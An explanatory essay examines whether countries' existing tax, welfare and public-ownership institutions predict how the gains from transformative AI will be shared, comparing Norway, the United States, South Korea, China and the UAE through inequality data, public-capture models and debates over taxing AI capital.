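# Do today's tax, welfare and ownership institutions predict who will gain from transformative AI?

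## What would it mean for today's institutions to predict who gains?

Countries divide their income in very different ways. Norway taxes heavily, runs extensive public services and owns a large investment fund built on oil money. The United States taxes less and leaves more to employers and private insurance. The United Arab Emirates levies no personal income tax and uses oil revenue to pay for much of what its citizens receive. Economists and political scientists have studied these arrangements for decades, mostly to explain why some societies are more equal than others. If AI made countries much richer, their existing taxes, benefits and public property might also predict who would get the money.

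Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work and affects the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Software and robots would qualify if they could run a freight company, from bookkeeping to loading, with hardly any staff, and do the same for most other businesses. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a stricter definition in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. The difference affects how the gains are shared, because some people may still earn good wages from whatever work isn't automated, but wages could dwindle as a source of income for nearly everyone if all of it is.

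On the continuity view, countries that share economic gains widely today will share AI's gains widely too, because the voters, parties, tax offices and expectations behind that sharing will still be there. Existing institutions would distribute the larger gains.

On the break view, those channels worked because governments and firms needed workers, and AI that replaces workers removes that need. Present differences between countries would then be a poor guide to the future, however stable they have been.

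### Incomes before and after the state

Redistribution institutions are the taxes, benefits, public services and public ownership through which a country changes who ends up with income. One example is a child benefit financed by income tax. Predistribution institutions shape pay and profits before taxes and benefits. They include wage bargaining, schooling and competition law. A minimum wage, for example, raises a cleaner's pay without any money passing through the treasury.

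Because of this, statisticians measure household income twice, before and after taxes and benefits. A nurse who earns 40,000 a year, pays 10,000 in income tax and receives 2,000 in child benefit has a market income of 40,000 and a disposable income of 32,000. To compare countries, statisticians mostly use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between the incomes of two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income. In a village of four people who earn 10, 20, 30 and 40, the Gini is 0.25. If the village taxes everyone at 20% and shares the revenue equally, incomes become 13, 21, 29 and 37 and the Gini falls by one fifth, to 0.20. American taxes and benefits reduce the Gini by about the same proportion, according to Our World in Data's *Income inequality before and after taxes* (2023).

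The name "market income" is partly misleading, because taxes and benefits affect it too. Our World in Data points out that people take them into account when deciding how many hours to work, how much to save and how much pay to demand. Someone who expects a public pension saves less privately, and then looks destitute in retirement when income is measured before taxes and benefits. Lower top tax rates give chief executives more reason to bargain hard for pay, which raises inequality before tax. Figures for income after taxes and benefits are also incomplete. They usually ignore value added tax, which takes a larger share of income from people who spend most of what they earn, and they leave out free schooling and health care.

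The case for predicting the future from present institutions relies on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to become harder to change later. In many countries' public pension systems, for example, today's workers pay for today's pensioners in return for a promise that the next generation will do the same for them. Switching to private savings accounts would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself, so the old scheme tends to stay. But a large enough change in the economy could alter the cost of switching.

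### Who can receive the gains

Gains from transformative AI can reach people by several routes. Owners receive profits, dividends and rising share prices. Workers receive higher pay if AI makes them more productive without replacing them. Consumers gain when prices fall. A family that gets legal advice for a hundredth of the old fee is better off even though its income has not changed, and this gain will not show up in a Gini coefficient. Residents can gain through the state, as services, benefits or a cash dividend. Foreigners can also gain, as owners of firms that operate in the country or as buyers of its exports.

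Growiec and colleagues write most of this down in one line. In their model, the total disposable income of a country's residents is

(1 − τK)(1 − ζK) × rK + (1 − τH) × wH + (1 − τAI)(1 − ζAI) × pAI + T

The first term is income from physical capital K, which earns r per unit. The second is pay, at wage w for human work H, and the third is income from AI services, which sell at price p. Each τ is a tax rate, each ζ is the fraction that foreigners own, and T is what the state pays back to residents. Governments set the tax rates and T. Technology largely determines how much income comes from capital, work and AI services, so the distribution can change a lot even if a country keeps its whole tax code. The formula leaves out the gains from falling prices. It also leaves out what residents or their government earn on assets abroad, which Growiec and colleagues deliberately exclude. The second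 omission is serious for Norway and the United Arab Emirates, whose state funds own shares around the world.

Pay is spread fairly evenly because, as Growiec and colleagues put it, everyone has exactly one brain, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. Citing Trammell and Patel, Growiec and colleagues give a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for American wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares, and they report that ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

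A hypothetical example shows how a shift in income from pay to capital can raise inequality. Suppose pay has a Gini of 0.4, capital income has a Gini of 0.9, and people rank in the same order in both. If pay falls from 60% of all income to 20%, the overall Gini rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though each person's share of each kind of income stays the same. If the state taxes all income at 20% and returns the money in equal parts, as the village did, the same shift raises the Gini of disposable income from 0.48 to 0.64. To hold it at 0.48, the state would have to double the tax to 40%.

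The claim that institutions will persist may mean that the rules stay the same, in which case inequality rises a good deal even in a country with a working welfare state. It may instead mean that the country keeps working to hold inequality at the level it is used to, in which case its tax and welfare rules have to expand. A long record of stable taxes supports the first reading, but most people hope for the second.

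### Ranking, share and living standards

Evidence about institutions can support three kinds of forecast. The first ranks countries by the share of AI's gains their publics will get, for example that Norway's public will get a larger share than America's. The second gives the size of the share, for example that Norway's public will get 40%. The third is about living standards, meaning what people will be able to buy, whatever their share. People often move from one kind of forecast to another without noticing, but getting one right does not mean getting the others right.

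| Country | Public share forecast from today's rules | Public share that arrives | AI gains per resident | Public part per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 50% | 15% | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| Midland | 35% | 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Southland | 20% | 5% | $120,000 | $6,000 |

Today's rules ranked the three countries correctly but overstated the share in every country by a factor of between three and four. A shock that hits all countries alike has this effect. For example, if AI companies everywhere book their profits in tax havens, every treasury collects less than its rules would predict, but the ranking can stay the same. The ranking by share does not predict whose living standards gain most from state payments. Southland's residents receive more money from the state than Northland's, despite Southland's smaller share, because Southland has most of the AI companies and its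 share is taken from a much larger total.

A likelihood ratio measures how much a success at ranking should count as evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a country with a generous welfare state strikes oil and spreads the proceeds widely. A reader might think this 60% likely if the continuity view is right and 30% likely if the break view is right. The ratio is 2, which doubles the odds in favor of the continuity view. A reader who started at even odds would move to two to one, or from 50% to about 67%.

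A more familiar kind of evidence is a generous welfare state that survives an ordinary recession intact. Both views predict this, because in a recession firms still need workers and most families still live on wages. If the event is 90% likely under each view, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the event shouldn't change anyone's mind, however often it recurs. Most of the reassuring history of welfare states is probably of this kind. The useful cases are those where the two views disagree, such as places where a government stopped depending on its people's work, or where a lot of money came from a source other than wages. Norway, Sweden and Denmark also don't count as three separate observations, because the Nordic countries copied so much from one another.

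### Five countries as they stand

The best-known classification of these differences comes from the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, who in 1990 sorted rich democracies into three welfare regimes. Liberal regimes, typified by the United States, offer modest benefits, often only to the poor, and leave the rest to private insurance. In conservative regimes such as Germany's, benefits depend on a person's occupation and past contributions. Social democratic regimes such as Norway's give generous benefits to all residents. Esping-Andersen mainly compared countries by "decommodification", the degree to which a person can live decently without selling their labour. This measure seems well suited to AI, but it shows how well someone can live without a job while most other people have one. A scheme that can support one adult in ten without work may not be able to support nine in ten.

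South Korea built its welfare state later and fits none of the three types well. China and the United Arab Emirates fall outside the scheme altogether. Together with Norway and the United States, these three countries make a useful set of cases because they differ in so many ways.

| Country | Gini before taxes and benefits | Gini after | Public social spending, % of GDP | Main public holdings of wealth |
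|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 0.50 | 0.39 | 19.8 | Small next to government debt |
| Norway | about 0.39 (implied) | 0.26 | 24.1 | Oil fund worth several years' GDP; majority of the oil company Equinor |
| South Korea | 0.41 | 0.33 | 15.3 | Large national pension fund, owed to contributors |
| China | no OECD figure | about 0.47 (national figure) | no OECD figure | Urban land, the largest banks, many big firms |
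| United Arab Emirates | no OECD figure | 0.26 (2018) | no OECD figure | Oil and gas reserves, Abu Dhabi's investment funds |

The spending figures, and the American and Norwegian Ginis after taxes and benefits, come from *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, and on average they spend 21.0% of GDP and have a Gini of 0.31. Norway's Gini before taxes and benefits is an estimate. An older OECD study found that taxes and benefits cut Norway's Gini by 33%, and if that still holds, a Gini of 0.26 afterwards implies about 0.39 beforehand. The American Gini before taxes and benefits is also uncertain. Our World in Data gives about 0.5, while Growiec and colleagues use 0.42.

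These rough numbers show two ways one country can be more equal than another. Norway and South Korea start at about 0.39 and 0.41 before taxes and benefits and end up 0.07 apart, so taxes and benefits account for most of the difference between them. Norway and the United States are already 0.11 apart before taxes and benefits and 0.13 apart afterwards, so most of their difference comes from people's pay and profits.

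South Korea also shows how much a single year's figures can miss. Its social spending grew by 12.2% a year between 2011 and 2021, against 5.7% across the OECD, according to National Assembly budget office figures reported in Asia Business Daily's *Welfare Budget Grows Rapidly, but Direction Lacking*. A forecaster who assumed that spending would stay at its 2011 level would have missed the expansion of the welfare state. The latest household survey, reported for the news site iNews24 by 김 (2026) in *소비쿠폰도 못 막았다…자산 불평등 2년연속 '역대 최악', 시장소득 격차도 최대*, provides a small, recent test of how far taxes and transfers offset market inequality. In 2025 the Gini of market income rose by 0.013 to 0.412, the largest rise on record, while the Gini of disposable income rose by only 0.002, to 0.327.

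Taxes and benefits absorbed most of the shock. Part of the extra support came from one-off consumption coupons, which the government issued per person. Richer households in South Korea are larger, averaging 3.29 members in the top fifth against 1.26 in the bottom fifth, so the coupons brought more money to well-off households than to poor ones. The Gini coefficient for wealth, however, reached 0.633, the highest since the series began in 2012, and the top tenth of households now hold 47% of total wealth. If income shifts from pay to capital, South Korea will start from this distribution of wealth.

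Social spending is a weaker guide to equality than its prominence suggests. The Netherlands devotes 18.9% of GDP to public social spending, a smaller share than the United States, but has a Gini of 0.29 against the American 0.39. Part of this discrepancy comes from how spending is counted. The OECD's *Social spending* page counts private health insurance and pensions separately from the public budget, and in 2021 these came to 12.8% of American GDP and 11.4% of Dutch GDP. Several Nordic governments also tax back part of the benefits they pay. After adding private spending and subtracting these taxes, the United States had the highest social spending in the OECD in 2021, though the pandemic distorted that year's figures. Much of the American total reaches people through an employer's health plan or pension, so it seems poorly suited to an economy with few employees.

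The figures for China and the United Arab Emirates deserve less trust. China's statistics office reported a Gini of about 0.47 in the early 2020s, well above the American figure, even though the Chinese state owns far more of its economy. The Emirati figure of 0.26 is a World Bank number that appears in a copy of Wikipedia's *List of countries by income inequality*. It would make the Emirates as equal as Norway, but roughly nine in ten people in the Emirates are foreign nationals, most of whom have no claim to the housing, jobs and allowances that citizens can expect. Forecasters who say the Emirati public will share in AI's gains therefore need to specify whether that public includes foreign nationals.

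Public ownership is the hardest column to quantify, and it may matter most. Norway's oil fund holds shares in thousands of companies abroad, so some of the profits of American and Asian technology firms already reach the Norwegian state without Norway taxing them. China's state also owns a great deal, but the country's high Gini coefficient shows that public ownership does not spread income by itself, because someone has to decide to pay out the returns.

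### Where Europe's equality comes from

The pre-tax gap between Norway and the United States is part of a wider pattern. In the leading study of it, *Why Is Europe More Equal than the United States?*, Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin (2022) combined household surveys, tax records and national accounts to assign all national income, including the profits that companies keep, to individuals. They covered 26 European countries from 1980 to 2017 and compared the results with equivalent American series. They conclude that predistribution, rather than taxes and transfers, explains why Europe is more equal.

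In 2017 the poorer half of Americans received less than 12% of national income before taxes, compared with 20% for the poorer half in Western and Northern Europe and more than 25% in Norway. Taxes and transfers then gave the poorer half another 6% of national income in the United States and about 4% in Western and Northern Europe. European governments collect much more, 47% of national income against 28%, but they raise a large part of it through taxes on consumption, which poorer people pay too, and return much of it as pensions.

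This contradicts what the OECD had long reported, and Blanchet and colleagues trace the disagreement step by step, using the top tenth's share of income. In surveys alone, the American share exceeds the European one by 2.6 percentage points before taxes and benefits and by 4.7 points after them, so redistribution seems to explain 45% of the final gap. But surveys miss many of the very rich, especially in the United States. With tax records added, the gaps become 5.8 and 7.2 points, and redistribution explains only 19% of the final gap. Once retained profits, consumption taxes and public services are also included, the gap is 8.1 points before redistribution and 6.7 points after, so American redistribution narrows it.

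The direction of this finding looks solid, but its size depends on definitions. People's Policy Project's *The Trouble with Analyzing Redistribution* (2022) objects that the study counts old-age, disability and unemployment benefits as income before taxes, although most people would consider them central to a welfare state. It also disputes the handling of public services other than health. The first objection is fair as a matter of language. When "pretax" income includes those benefits, the starting gap is 11.4 points, and American redistribution appears to close 41% of it. But the fall from 8.1 to 6.7 points already treats pensions as redistribution, and by that measure the United States still redistributes more. On public services, Blanchet and colleagues tried dividing all of them equally per person, and the United States remained ahead. They concede that their data do not show who uses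 which services in every country they cover, and they cite single-country studies as promising attempts to find out.

It is less certain why Europe's bottom half is better paid. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Blanchet and colleagues point to equal access to education and health care, union membership and labour market regulation. Their method shows that the gap exists before taxes but not which policy created it, so "predistribution" is partly a name for whatever redistribution does not explain. They tested one rival explanation, that high taxes on top earners hold down top pay. Even assuming an effect at the strong end of their estimates, they found that America's lower top tax rates accounted for only a small part of the difference between the two continents.

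This finding complicates forecasts about AI. Schooling, union contracts and labour law made Europe more equal by improving what people could earn. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to stop being the main way of distributing income as the labour share (the part of national income that goes to pay for work) falls. If they are right, Europe would lose its main means of reducing inequality. That would leave taxes, transfers and property, and Europe's lead over the United States in taxes and transfers is small or, on these figures, absent. Even the ranking of countries, the easiest of the three forecasts, could then change.

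Europe would still have the advantage of a far larger fiscal system, with established tax offices, payment systems and public acceptance, although AI may erode the wages and spending it taxes. Whether Europe could shift that system towards capital is a separate question. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only policies aimed at the ownership of machines and computing power, or at the income from them, will reduce inequality much. Of the five countries here, Norway comes closest to having such a policy, as a result of finding oil.

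## What would today's tax and ownership rules collect from AI profits?

Suppose no country changes its laws. An American firm pays an American AI developer $100 for bookkeeping software. The developer spends $60 on computing, electricity and staff, which leaves $40 of profit. Federal law sets the corporate tax rate at 21%, but deductions and credits bring the average rate companies pay closer to 14.5%, so the Treasury gets $5.80. The other $34.20 belongs to the shareholders. If the developer pays it out as a dividend, many of them owe income tax on it, although pension funds and charities mostly don't. If the developer buys more chips with it, nobody owes more tax for now.

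Effective public capture is the share of AI-generated capital income that reaches the state through taxes, fees or ownership. It is 14.5% here, or $5.80 out of $40, before any tax on dividends. It would be lower if the developer booked its profit in a tax haven, and higher if the government owned some of the shares.

### How productive would AI have to be?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, compared countries by how productive AI would have to become before their governments could fund a large cash transfer from AI profits. The transfer would cost 11% of GDP a year, or about $12,000 for each American adult. Nayebi uses it as a benchmark and does not recommend it.

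In the model, which Nayebi has since revised, machines do a fixed share of all tasks and people do the rest. AI makes the machines γ times as productive at their own tasks, with γ equal to 1 before AI. The government can afford the transfer once γ reaches

γ* = [ (B/Y) ÷ ( Θ × (1 − c) × ᾱ^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ ) ]^σ

The symbols, with Nayebi's values for the United States, are:

- B/Y: the cost of the transfer as a share of GDP, 0.11
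- Θ: effective public capture, 0.145
- c: the share of AI income that goes on computing, energy, safety and compliance, 0.60
- ᾱ: the share of tasks that machines can do, 0.42
- A: the general level of productivity, about 1.07
- κ: the capital stock divided by a year's output, about 3.3, which follows from the rates of saving, growth and depreciation
- σ: how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another, 0.66
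- ρ: (σ − 1)/σ, about −0.52

The last three terms inside the brackets multiply to about 0.14, so before AI the machines' owners receive about 14% of GDP. Costs use up 60% of that, and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, or about 0.8% of GDP. The transfer costs about 13.5 times as much. In the model, the machines' share of income grows in proportion to γ to the power 1.52 (which is 1 ÷ 0.66). To pay for the transfer, γ therefore has to reach 13.5^0.66, or 5.6.

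For other countries, Nayebi changes only Θ, and the threshold is inversely proportional to Θ^0.66. Japan's rate of 29.7% is 2.05 times the American 14.5%. Dividing the American threshold of 5.6 by 2.05^0.66 gives 3.5, Nayebi's figure for Japan. The table below adds the second American row and the last column to Nayebi's results.

| Baseline | Rate used for capture | Kind of rate | AI productivity needed | Revenue if AI capital earned all of GDP |
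|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5% | Effective, federal | 5.6 times | 5.8% of GDP |
| United States, recomputed | 21% | Statutory, federal | 4.4 times | 8.4% of GDP |
| Singapore | 17% | Statutory | 5.0 times | 6.8% of GDP |
| Sweden | 20.6% | Statutory | 4.4 times | 8.2% of GDP |
| Norway | 22% | Statutory | 4.2 times | 8.8% of GDP |
| Japan | 29.7% | Standard rate for large firms | 3.5 times | 11.9% of GDP |
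| United Arab Emirates | 9% | Statutory, federal | 7.7 times | 3.6% of GDP |
| One-third capture | 33% | Hypothetical | 3.2 times | 13.2% of GDP |

The American rate is an effective rate, an estimate of what companies actually pay, while the others are statutory rates or standard calculations from them. At its own statutory rate of 21%, the United States needs AI to be 4.4 times as productive, the same as Sweden. This comparison is still unfair to the United States, because the Japanese rate includes local taxes and the American one omits state taxes. Nayebi calls the rates scenario anchors and warns that what governments capture in practice depends on deductions, enforcement and profit shifting. Ranking the countries properly would require effective rates for all of them.

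The remaining ranking has little to do with types of welfare state. Sweden and Norway fund generous benefits largely by taxing work and spending, and they tax company profits about as much as the United States does. Japan, which does not have a Nordic-style welfare state, taxes profits more. Norway's generous benefits are therefore not evidence that it would collect an unusually large share of AI profits through tax.

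More seriously, the model lets AI capital's share of GDP grow past 100%. The last column shows what each treasury would collect if AI capital earned all of GDP and nobody earned wages. The United States would collect 5.8% of GDP, about half the cost of the transfer, and better AI could not close the gap because capital can't earn more than all of GDP. The formula gives a threshold of 5.6 only because it ignores this limit, and capital's share at that threshold would be 190%. With costs at 60%, a government needs to capture at least 27.5% of AI profits to fund the transfer, and only Japan's rate and the one-third benchmark are that high. A transfer of 5% of GDP avoids the problem, and Nayebi puts the American threshold for it at 3.3.

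The 60% is a guess that Nayebi bases on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins. It also understates what the government would collect, because the money an AI developer spends on chips and electricity is income for chipmakers and power companies, which pay tax too. If the government captured 14.5% of the whole amount, it could fund the transfer once AI capital earned about three quarters of GDP. That would be a very different economy from today's, but not an absurd one under the definition of transformative AI.

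Nayebi concludes that raising capture from 15% to a third matters more than going from there to full nationalization. This is true for the productivity threshold, because of the 0.66 exponent, but not for revenue, since each extra point of capture brings in the same amount.

### What governments tax now

Governments get only a small share of their tax revenue from company profits. Corporate income tax made up 11.9% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Personal income tax, which falls mainly on pay, made up 24.5%, and property taxes 5.1%. Nearly all the rest came from social security contributions, which employers and workers pay on wages, and from taxes on goods and services. Total tax revenue averages 34.1% of GDP across the OECD, so corporate income tax raises about 4% of GDP.

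Governments have come to rely more on taxing wages. The OECD (2025) reports that revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 member countries between 2023 and 2024 as governments raised effective tax rates on labour, and that social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect transformative AI to erode the tax base in two stages, beginning with pay. In their model, the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP, is

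(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax reduces their take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income, and 9.5% when capital takes 90%. Few governments try to collect anything near the maximum today, but at 9.5% the maximum would be below what many of them already collect from work. The limit is a share of GDP, though. As Korinek and Lockwood note, if AI also makes GDP several times larger, the sum that governments collect from wages could hold steady or even rise. A government that only wanted to keep paying for today's services at today's prices might then manage, while one that wanted to hold inequality steady would not.

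For this stage Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption. A person who lives on dividends pays no tax on wages but would pay a consumption tax when spending the money. A constant tax on spending works much like a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. It does not discourage saving, because it takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later. American taxes total about a quarter of GDP, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all of this from consumption would take a high rate, about 37.5%.

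Differences between countries' tax systems would matter a good deal. European countries already collect value added tax on most of what people buy, while the United States has no such tax and relies on sales taxes that vary by state. Value added tax falls on poorer people too, but if wages dwindled it could become the most useful part of Europe's tax systems, provided that governments returned the revenue to everyone in equal amounts.

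In Korinek and Lockwood's second, more speculative stage, autonomous AI systems would produce most output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes, such as building more computers. A tax on human consumption would miss that share, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4%.

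Corporate tax already applies to entities that aren't people, but governments designed it to leave much of capital income untaxed. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and earns $200 million a year after wear and tear, and its investors would have accepted $80 million. The $80 million is a normal return and the other $120 million is rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring the product to market. Companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which comes close to exempting the normal return, so the tax falls mainly on the $120 million. When governments let firms write off equipment faster than it wears out, a debt-financed project can even receive a net subsidy.

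Today's corporate taxes would therefore collect a lot from an AI monopoly but little from an industry in which competition had driven profits down to normal, because the gains would go to customers as lower prices. Nayebi's model contains the same trade-off. A concentrated AI industry leaves more profit to tax but makes everyone dependent on a few suppliers.

The record so far gives the continuity view some support. The average statutory corporate tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019 and then held roughly steady, according to RegFollower's summary of OECD data. Yet Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax grew from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, on average across 135 jurisdictions. This average is higher than the OECD's because poorer countries rely more on taxing companies. If AI raises the profits that companies declare, governments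 will automatically collect some of the increase.

### Gains that are not yet income

Much of the money that AI has made for people so far has come from rising share values rather than profits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. They closed at $97.17, giving the company a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) gives a lower closing value of $1.27 trillion. On either figure, the owners had gained more than a trillion dollars in five years. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford's business school points out in Cameron's article that the company had only just started to make an operating profit, and on thin margins, so a tax on profits collects next to nothing from a gain like this.

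Income tax adds little at first. Cameron reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders now owns more than $20 billion. Americans owe no federal income tax on a rise in the price of their shares until they sell, when the rate on long-held shares is at most 23.8%. Owners who need cash can borrow against the shares instead. If they keep the shares until they die, their heirs count gains only from the price on the day of death, so the earlier gain is never subject to income tax, although a large estate may owe estate tax.

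Company accounts can make the gap between wealth and income look even wider, because a rise in a company's value can appear as a loss. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors could turn into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the notes became more valuable as the company did, and the accounts showed a "loss" of about $80 billion, even though cash flow in the first half of the year was positive.

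Anthropic's employees are a partial exception. Cameron values their options and other stock pay at more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price. American law treats most stock pay as wages when an employee receives the shares or exercises the options, so much of this money will be taxed as ordinary income. At the top federal rate of 37%, the $270 billion would yield about $100 billion in tax, though over several years and only if the share price holds up. Anthropic can usually deduct the amount taxed as wages from its own taxable profit, which offsets part of that revenue. The largest early source of public revenue from this AI fortune may therefore be a tax on labour.

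Governments can collect some of the rest later. A share price reflects expected future profits, and if Anthropic earns those profits, governments can tax them then. There is also a decent argument for waiting, because share prices can fall quickly. Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion during its first day of trading but had fallen well below that by the close, so a tax bill based on the highest price would have charged people for money they never had. But waiting greatly benefits the owner, who keeps earning returns on the unpaid tax and has time to move to another country.

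Norway taxes its residents' net wealth every year at around 1%, including shares they have not sold. A founder with $20 billion would owe something like $200 million a year there, perhaps less after the discounts Norwegian law allows on shares. In recent years, a number of rich Norwegians have moved to Switzerland, and several have named this tax as a reason.

### Could a country tax AI capital on its own?

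An AI developer can shift its profits to a low-tax country more easily than its owners can move there. Its most valuable asset is a trained model, which is software, and it can assign the rights to a subsidiary in that country. Its sales offices elsewhere then pay the subsidiary royalties. Suppose the Swedish office takes in $100 million, spends $5 million locally and sends $93 million abroad as royalties. Sweden's 20.6% tax applies to the remaining $2 million and raises about $400,000. If the true profit on those sales is $40 million, Sweden has collected about 1% of it. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens.

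Buildings and machines are harder to move than royalties, so tax havens have mostly attracted income booked there on paper rather than factories. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would make factories easier to move too. Factories today have to be near skilled workers, but robot factories could go almost anywhere, possibly even to international waters or space, where no country has the right to tax them.

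Fast growth would have a similar effect even if no machine ever left the country. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can leave the old machines where they are and put all new money into the other country. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after most of a decade if returns are 5% a year, or in less than a year if they are 100%. Rapid obsolescence speeds this up, and Trammell cites an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value annually.

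Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow without limit if nobody acts, because almost all income would come from capital, and the rich save more and earn better returns. They see a steep, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. Capital would leave any country that imposed the tax alone, so they want governments to impose it together, which they think would be harder than it is now. In 2010 the United States forced Swiss banks to report on their American clients by threatening a 30% tax on payments to them. Switzerland had to give in because it was small, but a tax haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

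If Trammell and Patel are right about capital mobility, the countries that try hardest to tax capital would lose the most revenue. Their lead over other countries could shrink or even reverse, so a forecast based on current tax rates could get the ranking wrong as well as the amounts.

Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that coordinating the tax worldwide would not stop people from saving less. Suppose people save only if they earn at least 4% a year after tax. Under a worldwide tax of 50%, an investment has to earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned 6%. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less, while savers still get their 4%. Albrecht also sees a contradiction in the original essay, because the explosion of wealth can happen only if capital responds strongly to returns, and in that case its owners can pass a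 tax on to workers.

Albrecht also doubts that the explosion will happen. For capital to take all income without making labour worthless, its return before depreciation would always have to exceed the depreciation rate plus the minimum return savers will accept, however much capital had accumulated. With chips losing 30% of their value a year, that means a return of 33% or more. Capital's share of income might therefore settle at 60% or 80%, which would leave wages to protect and tax.

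This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily while most people still live on wages, but it weakens as wages shrink as a share of national income. If pay were 5% of national income, a tax that cut wages by a fifth would cost workers 1% of national income, and the revenue could easily be worth several times that to them. Albrecht's calculation counts the pay workers lose but not what the government does with the revenue. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth, and that the loss would be greater than today because saving would drive growth directly.

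Much also depends on how much of AI's profit is rent, meaning profit above the normal return. A developer with a model that nobody can match would keep selling it under a much higher tax, because it would otherwise earn nothing. Albrecht's reasoning applies to the normal return, which existing corporate taxes already mostly spare. He acknowledges that taxes on consumption and land also avoid his objection. In a later note to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would be efficient in a fully automated economy, but they argue that it would still let ownership become completely concentrated.

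### Governments as shareholders

A government that owns shares in a company can benefit from its profits without having to find them. If the government taxes profits at rate t and owns a fraction s of the company, it has a claim on t + (1 − t) × s of the profit. Singapore's corporate tax rate is 17%. With a 20% stake in the AI firms operating there, it would have a claim on 17% of their profits plus a fifth of the remaining 83%, or about 34% in total. This is slightly more than Nayebi's one-third benchmark. The United Arab Emirates, with its 9% tax, would need a stake of about 26% to reach the benchmark.

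Shares also rise in value before the company makes any profit, so a public owner benefits from gains like those of Anthropic's founders. Korinek and Lockwood like public ownership because it pays little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI replaces workers, which is when revenue from taxes on wages would collapse.

Singapore's government may spend up to half of the long-run returns it expects on reserves invested by the central bank, GIC (a state investment company) and Temasek (a state holding company). The rest stays invested for later generations. Under this rule, the stake in the example above, worth about 17% of AI profits, would support yearly spending of about 8% of those profits.

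Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, has its own large state investors, including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala. Because of them, Nayebi treats the Emirati threshold of 7.7 as a figure for taxes alone. The real public claim is surely larger, but it is hard to say by how much. The funds belong to Abu Dhabi, not the federation, and no published rule like Singapore's ties their returns to what residents receive.

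A 20% stake in every AI firm is also far more than any diversified fund would hold. Norway's oil fund owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. But Norway has less than 0.1% of the world's people, so even a small share of global profits can be worth a lot to each Norwegian. Nayebi's measure, which divides public revenue by AI income, doesn't show this. A small country with large investments abroad could gain a lot from AI while capturing hardly any of the profits made at home.

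China's government owns far more companies than any of these, but its example shows that ownership may bring little money into the budget. In 2013 the Communist Party's leadership set a target for state firms to hand over 30% of their profits by 2020. According to finance ministry accounts, state firms earned about 4.6 trillion yuan in 2023, and the separate budget that collects their dividends took in about 670 billion, or roughly 15%. The firms also pay corporate tax, but they keep and reinvest most of what remains.

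Chinese state holdings are also concentrated in banking, energy and telecommunications, while private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek develop much of the country's leading AI. The state would gain from their success through taxes and through the state-owned banks and power companies that sell to them. It also has enough control over private firms to demand more. Given the record of the state firms, it seems doubtful that the state would pass the money on to households.

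### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

Most countries have no major AI developer. If firms in these countries replace local staff with foreign AI, the countries lose the income tax and social contributions on those wages, and the profit from the AI appears in another country. The researcher Yelizarova cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, with $1.7 trillion of that going to developing countries other than China.

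Trammell and Patel are more pessimistic about the long run. For about 75 years the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest, because imported machinery could make their many workers much more productive. Under full automation an extra worker would add little, and each country's income would depend mainly on the capital it already has. Natural resources would not make up the difference, because they earn around 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

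A country in this position can tax the payment instead of the profit. Suppose a bank pays a foreign developer $1 million for AI services, and the bank's government makes it withhold 10%, or $100,000, in tax. If the developer's profit on the sale is $400,000, the tax equals 25% of the profit, a larger share than the American government collects on average. The payment is also harder to hide through accounting than the profit is. But many tax treaties limit withholding taxes or rule them out for ordinary services. A developer with few competitors may also charge the bank more to cover the tax, so that local customers end up paying it.

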